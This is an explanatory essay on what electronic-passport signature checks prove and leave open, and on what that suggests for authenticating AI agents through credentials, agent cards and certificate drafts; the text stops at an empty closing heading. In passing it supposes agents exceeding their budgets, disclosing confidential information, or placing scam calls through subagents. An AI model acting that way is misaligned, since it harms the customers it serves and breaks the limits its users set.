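# Lessons from Electronic Passports for Authenticating AI Agents

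## E-passports, digital signatures and AI agents

An electronic passport, or e-passport, is a passport booklet with a computer chip inside. The chip stores the holder's photograph, a copy of the details on the photo page, and a digital signature. The issuing state computes this signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, publishes the specifications in its Document 9303. According to ICAO, more than 140 states and other bodies issue e-passports, and over 1 billion are in circulation. Governments have some twenty years of experience with these signatures.

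People who build and regulate AI agents now face a problem that looks similar. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions online on someone's behalf, such as browsing, buying or calling other services. A website that receives a request from an agent can't check a face or a physical document, and several groups want to give agents signed credentials. How well passports can guide that work depends partly on what the chip changed about border checks.

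### Passports before and after the chip

Before passports had chips, officers judged them by sight and touch. *Border Security* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the routine at American ports of entry. Many officers told the auditors that they relied on two or three features, such as the watermark and the raised ink of intaglio printing, which they could feel. They looked for signs of alteration, checked the expiry date, compared the photograph with the traveller and noticed whether the booklet felt right. They also asked questions and watched how people behaved. Because they had little time, they sent doubtful cases to a second officer, who had microscopes, special lamps and more databases.

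Printing errors gave away a counterfeit US passport in June 2006, but better forgeries could pass a first look. The 1994 US passport design had a laminated photograph that forgers could cut out and replace. The 1998 design printed the photograph onto the page, which made replacing it harder but still possible. In April 2007, 20 million of the 1994 booklets were still in circulation.

A counterfeiter makes a false document, a forger alters a genuine one, and an impostor carries a genuine document that belongs to someone else. Of the 1,429 fraudulent US passports that officers caught in fiscal year 2006, impostors carried 971, and the other 458 were counterfeit or altered. Among fraudulent US visas, which are stuck into foreign passports, most were counterfeit or altered (2,865), and impostors carried only 173. These figures leave out fraud that officers missed, including any forgeries good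 enough to pass inspection.

Chips were added to passports in large part to stop impostors. Hoepman, Hubbers and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Crossing Borders* that passports had already become hard to forge, so criminal organisations collected genuine ones and chose the one whose photo looked most like the member who needed a new identity. Biometrics (measurable features of the body, such as the face or fingerprints) were originally added to passports to stop this look-alike fraud.

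ICAO had worked on biometric travel documents since 1997 and adopted its blueprint on 28 May 2003. SecureIDNews (2003) reported that ICAO chose the face as the feature that every country's machines should be able to compare, and a contactless chip because bar codes could not hold the images. It added a signature scheme to protect the chip's data, including the photograph, against unauthorised changes, so that an officer or a machine can compare the traveller with the original photograph.

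US law pressed other countries to adopt electronic passports. Under the US Visa Waiver Program, citizens of participating countries can visit for up to 90 days without a visa. A 2002 act required those countries to have plans for biometric passports by 2004. The United States extended that deadline twice, according to Nextgov's *DHS blinks on deadline for e-passports, allows digital photos* (2005). The final deadline for chips was 26 October 2006, after which travellers with newly issued passports that lacked a chip would need a visa. On that day, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2006) reported that 24 of the 27 countries were compliant. Andorra, Brunei and Liechtenstein were late. About 15 million people a year travelled under the programme, so governments had a strong reason to comply.

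Belgium was the first country to issue a passport to the ICAO standard, in 2004, according to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, and by 2013 more than 100 countries were issuing them. The United States issued its first e-passports in December 2005 and was still using up its old blank booklets in the summer of 2007.

### How a digital signature works

Suppose a university emails a graduate's transcript to an employer. The employer wants to know that the university issued it and that nobody changed the grades on the way.

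The university first runs the file through a hash algorithm, a public procedure that condenses data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one grade changes the hash, and with a good algorithm nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The university also has a key pair, two mathematically linked values. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, from which nobody can in practice work out the private one. The university computes the signature from the hash and the private key, then sends it with the transcript.

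The employer computes the hash of the file that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it. In symbols, with *m* for the file, H for the hash algorithm, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key, the university computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

and the employer accepts the transcript if Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*) comes out true. The test fails if anyone has altered *m*, or if someone without *sk* made up *s*.

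Digital signatures depend on two assumptions, as GAO's *Border Security* (2010), an audit with an appendix on the subject, points out. The signer must have sole control of the private key, and the person checking the signature must be sure that the public key belongs to the signer. The second assumption is easy to overlook. A fraudster can quickly generate a new key pair, sign a false transcript with the private key and enclose the public key under a university's name. The signature will then pass the mathematical check.

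A certificate closes that gap. It is an electronic document that contains the university's name and public key, signed by a certificate authority, a third party that the employer already trusts, perhaps the education ministry. The employer uses the ministry's public key to check the certificate, then uses the university's public key from the certificate to check the transcript. Certificates expire, and the authority can revoke one early, for instance when a private key leaks. Together, the authorities, certificates and rules form a public key infrastructure, or PKI. GAO counts people, policies, hardware and software among its parts.

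With an e-passport, the issuing state plays the roles of both the ministry and the university, because it runs its own certificate authority, which certifies the keys that sign individual passports. The signature shows who vouched for the data and that the data have not changed since, but not that they were correct when signed. If a clerk types in the wrong grade before the university signs a transcript, the transcript will still pass every check.

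### AI agents and the services they deal with

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to take action. An agent makes decisions as it runs to pursue a goal, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer fixed beforehand. An agent's instructions are also less explicit. A click on a "buy" button clearly records what the customer wanted, but an agent may have to infer its task and the limits of its authority from a forwarded email or a spoken request.

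By late 2026 such agents were consumer products. OpenAI launched its Dots, a rival to Meta's Muse, in September and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the drop, reads the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

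A shop may not know that software sent a request. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains that some agents run in the cloud and sign their traffic, while others work through the customer's own browser or phone. When an agent uses the customer's browser or phone, the shop can receive exactly the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer.

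In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives several reasons why a shop might need to identify an AI agent. If an agent exceeds its budget or discloses something confidential, somebody has to work out who bears the loss. A service that recognises an agent can give it information in a more convenient form and separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. A business that relies on advertising and upgrades has a commercial interest in detecting agents because they will never see either. Agents may also need to identify other agents, since an agent can pass parts of a task to subagents, and whoever hears from a subagent has to decide how far to rely on it.

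These purposes require different information, and Flanagan observes that for some of them a service may not have to identify the agent at all. Identification can also threaten users' privacy. An agent searching for a flight may have access to information about its user's medical condition and about a job interview that the user is hiding from an employer. An identifier that stays the same across sites could let companies piece such details together. Interest in identifying agents is still strong. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cerf, one of the internet's founding engineers, had joined a project to show websites who is behind an agent.

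### Who, whether, what and who answers

Talk of "agent identity" often runs four questions together. The refund request shows how they come apart.

| Question | A traveller at a border | An agent asking a shop for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: who is this? | The name, nationality and passport number | The software, the particular running copy, the operator, the customer |
| Authentication: is the claim true? | Whether the state issued this passport, and to this person | Whether the request really comes from that operator and for that customer |
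| Authorisation: what may it do? | Whether the traveller may enter, for how long and for what purpose | Whether the customer approved this request, and whether the shop's rules allow it |
| Accountability: who answers for it? | The traveller, in person | The customer, the operator or someone else, depending on contract and law |

A passport addresses identification and authentication. It settles authorisation only for citizens coming home, whose nationality gives them a right to enter. Everyone else needs a separate decision to be admitted. Even a US visa, GAO notes, only allows its holder to travel to a port of entry and ask for admission, and the officer there decides. The passport does not have to do much about accountability, because its holder is standing at the booth, where an officer can question, refuse or detain them.

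With agents, establishing one of the four does not necessarily establish the others. Knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether the request is permissible, and Flanagan writes that an agent might prove it is authorized to do something without disclosing who authorized it. South adds that agents often act under their users' own logins. The service's records then attribute the agent's actions to the user, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who was responsible for what.

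### The argument from passports to agents

The case for learning from passports can take the form of an argument in four steps.

1. Border control improved when it moved from judging how a passport looks to checking who signed its data.
2. A website, or another agent, cannot judge an agent by how it looks either.
3. Agents therefore need signed credentials.
4. The record of e-passports shows what to expect from such credentials, failures included.

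Step 1 oversimplifies the history. Officers began checking signatures but continued to inspect passports by eye. According to GAO, most of the security features in the US e-passport are still physical, and the chip is one more layer. Checking the signature alone also doesn't catch someone using another person's genuine passport, and such cases made up two-thirds of the fraudulent US passports caught in 2006. To catch them, a person or machine still has to compare the traveler's face with the picture. The word "improved" also needs evidence, because a signature on a chip protects a border only where the border authority checks it.

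Step 2 is the strongest. An agent's nearest equivalent to appearance is its behaviour, such as how fast it clicks or what its traffic looks like. Loosemore accepts that such signals can sometimes reveal automation, but they cannot reliably show on whose authority an agent acts. Even a perfect detector of automation would not help the shop distinguish a customer's agent from a fraudster's, since both are automated.

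Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because a service can restrict the action without identifying the actor. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo what the agent did, all of which work even when the agent presents no evidence about itself. A shop that pays refunds only to the card used for the purchase has less reason to care who requested one. The case for credentials looks better where an action is hard to reverse or where the wrong party stands to gain, but it needs evidence that credentials achieve something there that limits do not.

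The argument depends most on step 4, which nothing so far supports. Nearly all passport issuers are states with legal authority over their citizens, and each traveller has one face. The United States could also make other governments adopt the chip by threatening their citizens with visa queues. An agent has no face, can run in thousands of copies at once, can hand its work to other agents and doesn't cross a single border to reach the web. Whether the analogy holds despite these differences depends on whether anything can tie a credential to the agent that presents it, how authorities with no common superior come to accept one another's certificates, how quickly the people checking a credential learn that it has been withdrawn, and whether a successful check leads to anyone who will answer for the result. Passport failures caused by the cryptography, or by the institutions running it, are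 the most likely to recur with agents. Failures caused by faces, paper or physical border crossings are weaker evidence about agents.

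## What a passport's digital signature proves

Every e-passport must carry its issuing state's signature. Checking that signature is called passive authentication because the chip computes nothing. A reader copies the data from the chip and performs the check itself. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 11* (2015), which covers the security of the chip, makes passive authentication the baseline and lets states add further protections.

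### From the chip to the issuing state

The chip stores its data in numbered files called data groups. Data group 1 is a copy of the machine-readable lines at the foot of the photo page, which include the holder's name and date of birth. Data group 2 contains the photograph. Every state must include these two, and some add others, such as fingerprints.

When a state makes a passport, it hashes each data group and signs a list of the hashes with a document signer, a key it uses only to sign travel documents. The signed list is the Document Security Object. The state stores it on the chip with the document signer's certificate. In this certificate, the country signing authority (CSCA), which is the state's top certificate authority for passports, vouches for the document signer's public key.

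Under ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2021), this chain is short. Each state has one country signing authority, which certifies the state's document signers directly and has no authority above it.

Before a passport reader at the border can check the signature, it needs access to the chip. ICAO recommends that states lock the chip with a key derived from text printed inside the booklet, so that nobody can read a closed passport in someone's pocket.

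1. The reader copies the Document Security Object, including the document signer's certificate, from the chip.
2. It checks the certificate with the country signing authority's public key, which the border authority obtained beforehand and stored. It also checks that the state has not revoked the certificate.
3. It takes the document signer's public key from the certificate and uses it to check the signature on the list of hashes.
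4. It reads the data groups it needs, normally the text and the photograph.
5. It hashes each of these data groups and compares the result with the hash on the signed list.

Each data group has its own hash, so a reader can check the photograph without reading the fingerprints. A successful check therefore covers only the data groups that the reader has read.

A reader can take the certificate from the passport it is inspecting, because it trusts the certificate only if the country's key verifies it. Sinha (2010), in *A Survey of System Security in Contactless Electronic Passports*, calls this poor security practice, since the state may have revoked the certificate after storing it on the chip. This is a danger if the reader skips the revocation list, but the certificate's source makes no difference once the reader has checked the list.

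ICAO recommends but does not require some further checks. One is to compare the country code in the two certificates with the codes on the chip and the printed page. A reader stores certificates from many states, so without this comparison it could accept a passport in one state's name that another state had signed. Another is to check that the passport's issue date falls within the period when the state was using that document signer.

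An officer or a machine then compares the data from the chip with the printed page, and the photograph from the chip with the traveller's face. An impostor could load their own photograph onto a chip, so a match between face and photograph proves little until the reader has confirmed that the state signed the photograph.

### One changed letter

Suppose that a state issues a passport to Anna Berg. Real hashes are long, so this example uses invented ones of four characters. Data group 1, which contains her name, has the hash 7C1E, and her photograph in data group 2 has the hash 04B9. The document signer signs this list:

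data group 1: 7C1E
data group 2: 04B9

Suppose a forger can write anything to a passport's chip and wants to change the surname to BERK. According to ICAO's *Basics of ePassport Cryptography*, changing even one character makes verification fail. The step at which it fails depends on how much else the forger changes.

| What the forger does | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Changes BERG to BERK in data group 1 | The hash of data group 1 is now D3A0, but the signed list has 7C1E |
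| Also writes D3A0 into the list | The hashes agree, but the state's signature does not fit the altered list |
| Also signs the altered list with a new private key | The public key in the state's certificate does not fit the new signature |
| Also adds a false certificate for the new key | The country's public key does not verify the certificate |

In the first row, the signature on the list is still valid, and only comparing the hashes reveals the change. In the last row, the data on the chip is internally consistent, but the forgery fails only because the reader has a public key that did not come from the passport. Adding a false country certificate to the chip would not help the forger, because the reader would not use it.

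If the forger alters the printed G instead of the chip, passive authentication succeeds because the data on the chip are intact. The officer or machine has to notice that the printed name is BERK but the name on the chip is BERG. ICAO calls any such discrepancy a clear sign of tampering.

Four characters would be far too short for a real hash. With sixteen possible symbols for each character, there are only 16⁴ = 65,536 values, so a forger could keep making tiny changes to the altered file until its hash was 7C1E. SHA-256, one of the algorithms that ICAO permits, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, which makes such a search infeasible.

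### What a pass establishes

The check can be written as three conditions. Let *K* be the country's public key and *C* the contents of the document signer's certificate, which include the document signer's public key *k*. Let *L* be the list of hashes, and let *t* and *s* be the signatures on *C* and *L*. In slightly simplified form, a passport passes if

1. Verify(*K*, H(*C*), *t*) is true,
2. Verify(*k*, H(*L*), *s*) is true, and
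3. H(*D*) equals the matching entry in *L* for every data group *D* that the reader has read.

Condition 1 implies that someone with the country's private key certified *k* as a document signer's key. Condition 2 implies that someone with the private key matching *k* signed the list. Condition 3 implies that *D* is exactly what the signer hashed, because nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

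So if the check passes, someone with a signing key certified by this state signed these data, and the data have not changed since. To conclude that the state itself signed them, a verifier must make the usual assumptions that the state alone controlled both private keys and that *K* is its public key.

The signer does not have to be a government office. According to *Security Mechanisms in German Electronic Identity Documents*, a page from Germany's federal information security agency (BSI), the signature check shows that the data on a German document's chip are genuine and that the officially commissioned manufacturer put them there.

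The signature alone doesn't prove that a bona fide authority issued the passport the traveller is holding, although ICAO tells border authorities that the check confirms this. ICAO acknowledges in its technical standard that passive authentication does not prevent someone from copying the data exactly or substituting the chip, so a false booklet could contain genuine data.

### What a pass leaves open

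Even if the state has guarded its keys and the reader has the right certificate, a valid signature leaves five things unsettled.

1. The chip may be a copy. An exact copy of the data passes as easily as the original. Comparing the chip with the printed page helps to show that the two belong together, but not if someone has copied the page as well. Chip authentication, which tests for a secret key that a copy would lack, addresses this problem, but ICAO leaves it optional.
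2. The holder may not be the person named. An impostor who resembles the photograph benefits from the signature as much as the rightful holder does.
3. The state may have been wrong to issue the passport. If an applicant deceives the passport office, the document signer signs the false details like any others. ICAO deals with this problem separately, in a guide on evidence of identity that it issued in July 2026.
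4. Someone may have reported the passport stolen. The signature dates from the day of issue, and a theft does not alter it. A state can revoke a certificate, but ICAO provides no way to revoke the Document Security Object of a single passport. The border authority has to look elsewhere, for instance in the database of stolen and lost travel documents kept by INTERPOL, the international police organisation.
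5. The holder may intend harm. The signed data describe who the holder is and say nothing about what they plan to do.

The fourth gap arises because states use each signing key for many passports. According to ICAO, states commonly retire a document signer after three months or 100,000 documents, whichever comes first. Revoking a signer's certificate because of one theft could therefore make the check fail for tens of thousands of innocent travellers.

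A shop that receives a signed credential from an AI agent faces versions of all five gaps. Another program may have copied the credential, or the agent may not be working for the customer it names. The issuer may have vouched for the wrong party, or the customer may have since withdrawn permission. The agent may also use its access in a way that nobody wanted.

### From the forger's craft to the state's keys

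When officers judged passports by sight and touch, a forgery's success depended on the forger's skill and equipment and on the officer's knowledge and alertness. Sinha writes that ordinary reproduction technology could duplicate the printed text, photograph and signature well enough to pass traditional checks, whereas Hoepman and colleagues had considered passports hard to forge four years earlier. They may disagree partly because Sinha was discussing the printed details and not the special paper and inks around them.

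A better printer doesn't help a forger produce a valid signature. Checthe signature doesn't depend on an officer's skill at spotting fakes, so a small border post with the right certificates gets the same result as a forensic laboratory. Officers no longer have to rely only on knowing what every state's genuine passports look and feel like.

In exchange, the border authority now depends on things it cannot see, the first of which is how well the issuing state protects its private keys. A forger makes one booklet at a time, and each may show signs of forgery. But someone who obtained a document signer's private key could sign any number of false passports, and their signatures would be as valid as those on genuine ones. In the presentation *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, ICAO specialist Hornek (2026) says that the issuing state must keep exclusive control of its private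 key, and that the compromise of private keys "remains an issue", though not a cryptographic one.

To limit the damage from a leak, ICAO recommends that states keep the country's private key in a highly protected offline system and replace it every three to five years. It also recommends erasing a document signer's private key, in a way that auditors can check, once the last passport signed with it has been produced. The certificates have to last much longer than the private keys, because a passport issued on a key's last day may be valid for ten years. If a country's private key signs certificates for five years, its public key must therefore stay valid for about fifteen.

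A state that issues two million passports a year and retires each document signer after 100,000 passports needs at least 20 signers a year. A leak from one signer casts doubt on at most 100,000 passports. If the state replaces its country key every five years, a leak of that key casts doubt on all of the about ten million passports that depend on it.

The border authority also depends on the passport having been issued correctly. A passport obtained by deception is in one respect more dangerous than a good forgery, because no technical examination will find anything wrong with it. Officers who have learned to trust the signature may check everything else less carefully.

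Finally, the border authority needs the right certificates. Without Belgium's country certificate, a reader can't complete the signature check on any Belgian passport, so the check can't separate genuine passports from false ones. A reader with a false "Belgian" certificate would be worse off, because it would accept any passport the forger signed. The signature doesn't solve the problem of how states obtain one another's certificates or why they trust them.

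### Checking without asking the issuing state

ICAO stresses that validating a passport does not involve states exchanging travellers' personal data. The traveller brings that data to the border on the chip. States need only certificates and revocation lists from one another, and these concern keys rather than people. Sinha adds that a passport reader needs a connection only to update its revocation list, so the check can work at a remote post.

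The border authority could instead ask the issuing state about each passport as it arrives. That could catch a stolen passport, which checking the signature can't. But it would also show the issuing state where its citizens were travelling, and it would stop working whenever the connection failed.

The same choice arises for agents. If a shop can check an agent's credential with a public key it already has, the issuer doesn't learn which shops the agent visits. This solves only part of the privacy problem Flanagan describes, because the shop still sees whatever the credential contains. Passports don't show how to limit that disclosure, since a border officer reads the holder's full name and passport number every time.

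### Why the booklet still matters

ICAO advises border authorities to back up passive authentication, which checks the signature, by physically examining the booklet, and not to treat cryptography as the single deciding factor. One reason is that a copied chip can still pass passive authentication. Another is that some passports have no chip, and some chips don't work.

A passport whose chip has failed is still valid under ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 1*. The standard calls for a stricter inspection of the document and its holder, while allowing that the fault may be innocent. ICAO's guidance on inspection systems recommends that the officer's screen show a separate message when a passport does not respond. The officer should then work out whether the passport ought to have a chip, based on the symbol on the cover or on whether the issuing state has only e-passports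 in circulation. If it ought to, the officer may look for signs of deliberate damage to the chip and can send the traveller to a second inspection.

Sinha's list of threats includes tampering with the chip or its antenna so that no reader can get a response. The officer then has only the printed details to check, and the passport is as hard to forge as its paper and printing make it. A state that let its printing standards decline because the chip was secure would weaken the check that officers use when the chip fails.

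Physical features work on different principles from a signature. An anti-scan pattern, for example, consists of fine lines at varying angles that blend into the background of a genuine page. When someone photocopies or scans the page, a hidden image appears in the copy. An officer can check for this image without a certificate, a reader or electricity.

An agent's credential has no such second layer. If a website lets an agent carry on as before when it presents no credential, or one the website can't check, a fraudster has no reason to present one.

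## What identifies an AI agent and who can vouch for it

A person applying for a passport already has a name, a date of birth and a face, and keeps all three if the passport is lost. An AI agent may have nothing comparable. The company that runs it also starts it, names it and gives it a credential, possibly within the same second, and can then start another just like it. One has to decide what the name on an agent's credential refers to before asking who can vouch for the agent.

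### Four things a credential could name

The credential of the agent that asks a shop for a refund could name

- the model, which is the trained network that produces the agent's decisions,
- the deployment, which is the model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that someone has given it,
- the instance, which is a single running copy, or
- the operator, who is the person or organisation running it.

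Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make similar distinctions in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports. They warn that confusing the levels leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. For example, a description of the model does not identify a particular agent, because two companies can run the same model for different purposes.

Even "instance" has more than one meaning. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it for one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. People who run servers usually mean a process on a machine. One process can handle many customers' sessions, so a credential for the process may not show the shop which session sent the refund request.

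### Three hard cases

The differences show when an operator runs many copies of an agent, changes its model, or lets it start short-lived helpers.

| What the credential names | A thousand copies run at once | The model changes overnight | The agent starts a two-second helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One name, shared with every other operator's agents on that model | The name changes | Same name if the helper uses the same model |
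| Deployment | One name | The name changes only if the operator treats the new model as a new version | New name if the helper has different tools |
| Instance | A thousand names | A copy restarted on the new model gets a new name | New name, used for two seconds |
| Operator | One name | No change | No change if the same operator runs the helper |

Suppose one of the thousand copies floods the shop with malformed requests. If the shop can identify only the deployment, it must block all thousand copies or none. If each instance has its own name, the shop can block just the faulty copy and report it to the company running it, one of the uses Chan and colleagues envision.

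Instance names don't help a shop limit each customer to one discount voucher, because an operator can start a thousand instances, each with its own genuine name. Otsuka and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which hundreds of copies present the same credential to inflate their numbers in a vote or a reputation system. In both cases, whoever checks the agents needs to know how many people or companies are behind them. Passport offices face a milder form of this problem because each applicant has only one face, even when seeking a second identity.

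If the shop approves a deployment called ShopHelper on Monday after reading its test results, and the operator replaces the model that night, a credential naming the operator is still correct on Tuesday. A credential naming ShopHelper may or may not be misleading, depending on a naming convention that the operator controls. The test results describe a model that the deployment no longer uses. Chan and colleagues recommend that the part of an ID that identifies the system should change whenever the underlying model does, and that a system someone has trained further should get a new identifier linked to the old one.

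They imagine an agent that places scam phone calls through subagents, some running at different companies. If each subagent's ID links to the agent that started it, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Users could avoid such links, they concede, for instance by choosing a company that doesn't issue IDs.

The operator's name holds up best across all three cases but is the least informative about how the agent will behave, so most published designs combine several of the four.

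### What the published designs attest

Chan and colleagues wrote their 2024 proposal mainly for deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users. The deployer gives each instance of a system an identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. The deployer also attaches documentation of the system, a record of incidents, and links to any instances that started this one or were started by it. The agent then sends the ID with its requests.

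Before relying on an ID, a recipient needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated author wrote it, that it belongs to the instance presenting it, and that the author deserves trust. In a passport, passive authentication deals with the first two. The third resembles the problem of detecting a copied passport chip. An ID can meet all four conditions and still be wrong if the deployer made a mistake when writing it.

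South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation describes several ways to identify an agent without settling on one. The most likely for businesses in the near term is to extend the accounts they already give to software, adding the agent's model, provider and version. For agents that act for a consumer, the credential would derive from the user's login and identify the agent separately. A more ambitious approach gives each instance of an agent its own keys and a globally unique identifier that it can use anywhere.

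SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software processes, works inside an organisation's computer systems. A program on each machine inspects any process that requests a credential, checking which account it runs under, which software image it came from and which cloud machine it is on. If these match an entry that administrators have registered, the process receives a short-lived certificate. Of all these designs, SPIFFE comes closest to the passport office's position, because it inspects a process that already exists. But the inspection requires knowledge and control of the machines, as South points out, and a shop doesn't have these for an operator's servers. Otsuka and colleagues add that the certificate identifies the container and not its content, so it gives no assurance about what the process will do next.

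Web Bot Auth is meant for the open web. The operator of an agent platform signs each web request with a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a standard web address. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, defines the directory's format and a request field that gives its location. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the private key sent the request, but not which customer the agent is serving or whether that customer approved the action.

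A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, relies on agent cards. A card is a file at a standard address on the operator's website that lists the agent's name, version, skills and contact points. According to specification.website, the provider and signature fields are optional. To check a signed card, the recipient converts its text to a standard form and tests the signature against a public key. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide describes fetching this key from an address given with the signature. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, a signature ties the card to a key the recipient already trusts. Without that trust, an impostor could supply both the card and the key, like a forger who adds a false certificate to a passport chip.

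Payment schemes attest to other things, such as what a customer has authorised. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, the customer signs an instruction such as "buy this television if it falls below $700", and then signs an approval for the specific purchase. This is closer to a signed order than to a passport. For purchases authorised in advance, the agent can produce the approval itself once the customer's conditions are met, so the shop depends on the agent to judge those conditions correctly. KYAPay, a protocol for agents dealing with a shop for the first time, puts verified identity details and payment information into one signed token.

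Several people have drafted certificates specifically for agents. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, extends the ordinary internet certificate with fields for the agent's owner, its permissions, a trust level from 0 to 4 and an address for shutting it down. The agent's name, such as "procurement-bot" at a company's domain, identifies a deployment, and the certificate can last up to a year. Sharif's earlier draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026), instead puts an instance identifier in the name, has fields for the model and its version, and sets a default lifetime of one hour.

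The same author thus proposed certificates for two different things within four months. Under the later draft, ShopHelper's certificate could stay valid for months after the model changed, because the main set of agent fields does not include the model. The earlier draft handles model changes better but works poorly for short-lived helpers, because it recommends a minimum lifetime of five minutes. A helper that finishes in two seconds leaves a certificate valid for another 298 seconds.

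These designs differ greatly in standing. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF. One such draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has no formal standing in the standards process. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them.

| Design | What it mainly identifies | Standing |
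|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | Instance | Research proposal, 2024 |
| OpenID Foundation paper | Several options | White paper, October 2025 |
| SPIFFE | Running process | Established standard, in production use |
| Web Bot Auth | Operator of the agent platform | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 |
| A2A agent card | Deployment | Published specification with optional signatures |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Customer's instruction | Google protocol, new in 2025 |
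| KYAPay | Agent, with identity and payment details | Published protocol, described by South in 2025 |
| Certificate profile | Deployment and owner | Individual draft of 31 July 2026, expires 26 January 2027 |
| APKI | Instance | Individual draft of 10 April 2026, with a stated expiry of 10 October 2026 |

Web Bot Auth shows how a draft can gain standing. It too began as individual drafts. The working group's version replaced the last of these, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), but is still not a finished standard.

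NIST, the US standards agency, has not settled what identifies an AI agent or who can vouch for it. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity, covering authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, defences against malicious instructions, and governance. Another NIST centre launched an initiative on agent standards the same month. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April and found that the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation. They also discuss AIMS, an individual IETF draft that combines SPIFFE with credentials that tie an agent to its owner. The draft's security section was still a "TODO" placeholder.

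### Who stands behind each claim

A shop that reads "operated by Acme, never stores personal data" on an agent card needs to know who checked those claims. If they are unsigned, anyone who controls the website hosting the card could have written them. If Acme signed them, a shop with the right key can confirm that Acme made the claims, but not that they are true. The shop has assurance from someone other than Acme only if an independent party has examined the agent and signed the result.

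Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that A2A agent cards are self-declared. An operator states what the agent can do and who runs it, but no third party confirms where the model came from, how its developer trained it or whether it behaves as described. Signing the cards would protect honest operators from people who alter or imitate their cards, but a dishonest operator could still sign a false one.

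Two other individual drafts would change the cards without removing this limit. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would let an agent reveal only some of its capabilities to each recipient, whereas an ordinary card reveals them all. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) sets out a card for web agents that lists identity, purpose, expected request rates and keys, which the agent's side again supplies.

A certificate from an outside authority can look fully verified when the authority has checked only part of it. Under Sharif's certificate profile, the authority must confirm that an authorised platform made the request for the claimed owner, and that the owner controls the web domain in the agent's name. It should also verify the organisation's identity, but it does not have to check whether the listed capabilities are correct. A shop therefore receives a certificate with one signature covering both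 the domain, which the authority has verified, and the word "pay", which it has merely copied. A state, by contrast, is supposed to check both the name and the photograph before signing a passport.

How much this matters depends on the claim. In Sharif's profile a capability is a permission, and nobody can verify better than a company whether its own agent may spend its money. But a company is not a reliable source on whether its agent is safe, because it gains if others believe the claim.

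APKI addresses the ambiguity by recording whether the capabilities are self-declared, verified by the certificate authority, verified by a third party, or enforced by secure hardware. The certificate can also name the checker and link to the evidence. Sharif calls self-declared information about the model "trivially falsifiable" and says recipients who need high assurance should require at least the authority's verification. These labels would help a shop if the authority applying them carries out the checks.

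### Genuine passports on fraudulent applications

The US passport system shows what can happen when an issuer's checks are weak. Kutz (2010), who directed forensic audits at GAO, described the agency's undercover test in *State Department*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Investigators submitted seven fraudulent passport applications between March and May 2010.

| Outcome | Applications |
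|---|---|
| Passport issued and received by the investigators | 3 |
| Passport issued, then recovered from the mail | 2 |
| Application refused | 2 |

The State Department thus issued genuine passports for five of the seven applications. It recovered two of them, but only after one of the refused applications led it to discover the test. GAO had obtained four genuine passports in a similar test reported the year before.

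By 2010 the department issued only electronic passports, so these five had valid signatures. Kutz told the senators that criminals could get around electronic passport security by applying with stolen identities and fraudulent supporting documents.

Seven applications are too few to estimate how often such fraud succeeds, and GAO had designed them to contain warning signs. The test also does not show that chips caused fraud to move from forgery to issuance. GAO had been reporting weaknesses in the issuing process since 2005, the year of the first US e-passport, and had already found that identity theft was among the most common methods of passport fraud. But the result does show why one would expect such a move, since a signature does not make it harder to submit a false application.

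The department had tools that could have caught more of the applications. It used facial recognition software to find the last two passports, but had not used it when deciding whether to issue them. The same investigator's photograph appeared on all three passports that reached GAO. A senior State Department official blamed human error and an overwhelming workload, according to Government Executive's *GAO sting shows passport fraud remains a problem* (2010). The department issued 13.5 million passport books and cards in 2009, or about 37,000 a day.

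APKI recommends renewing a one-hour certificate after half its lifetime, so each running agent would need 48 certificates a day. An operator running a thousand copies would need 48,000 a day, more than the number of passports and cards the State Department issues daily. Human examiners could not look at each one. Most would be routine renewals, so a careful authority would have to concentrate on the operator's first enrolment and on automatic checks of any later changes. A fraudulent operator that got through enrolment could obtain valid certificates for as many agents as it wanted.

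### Who could keep the register

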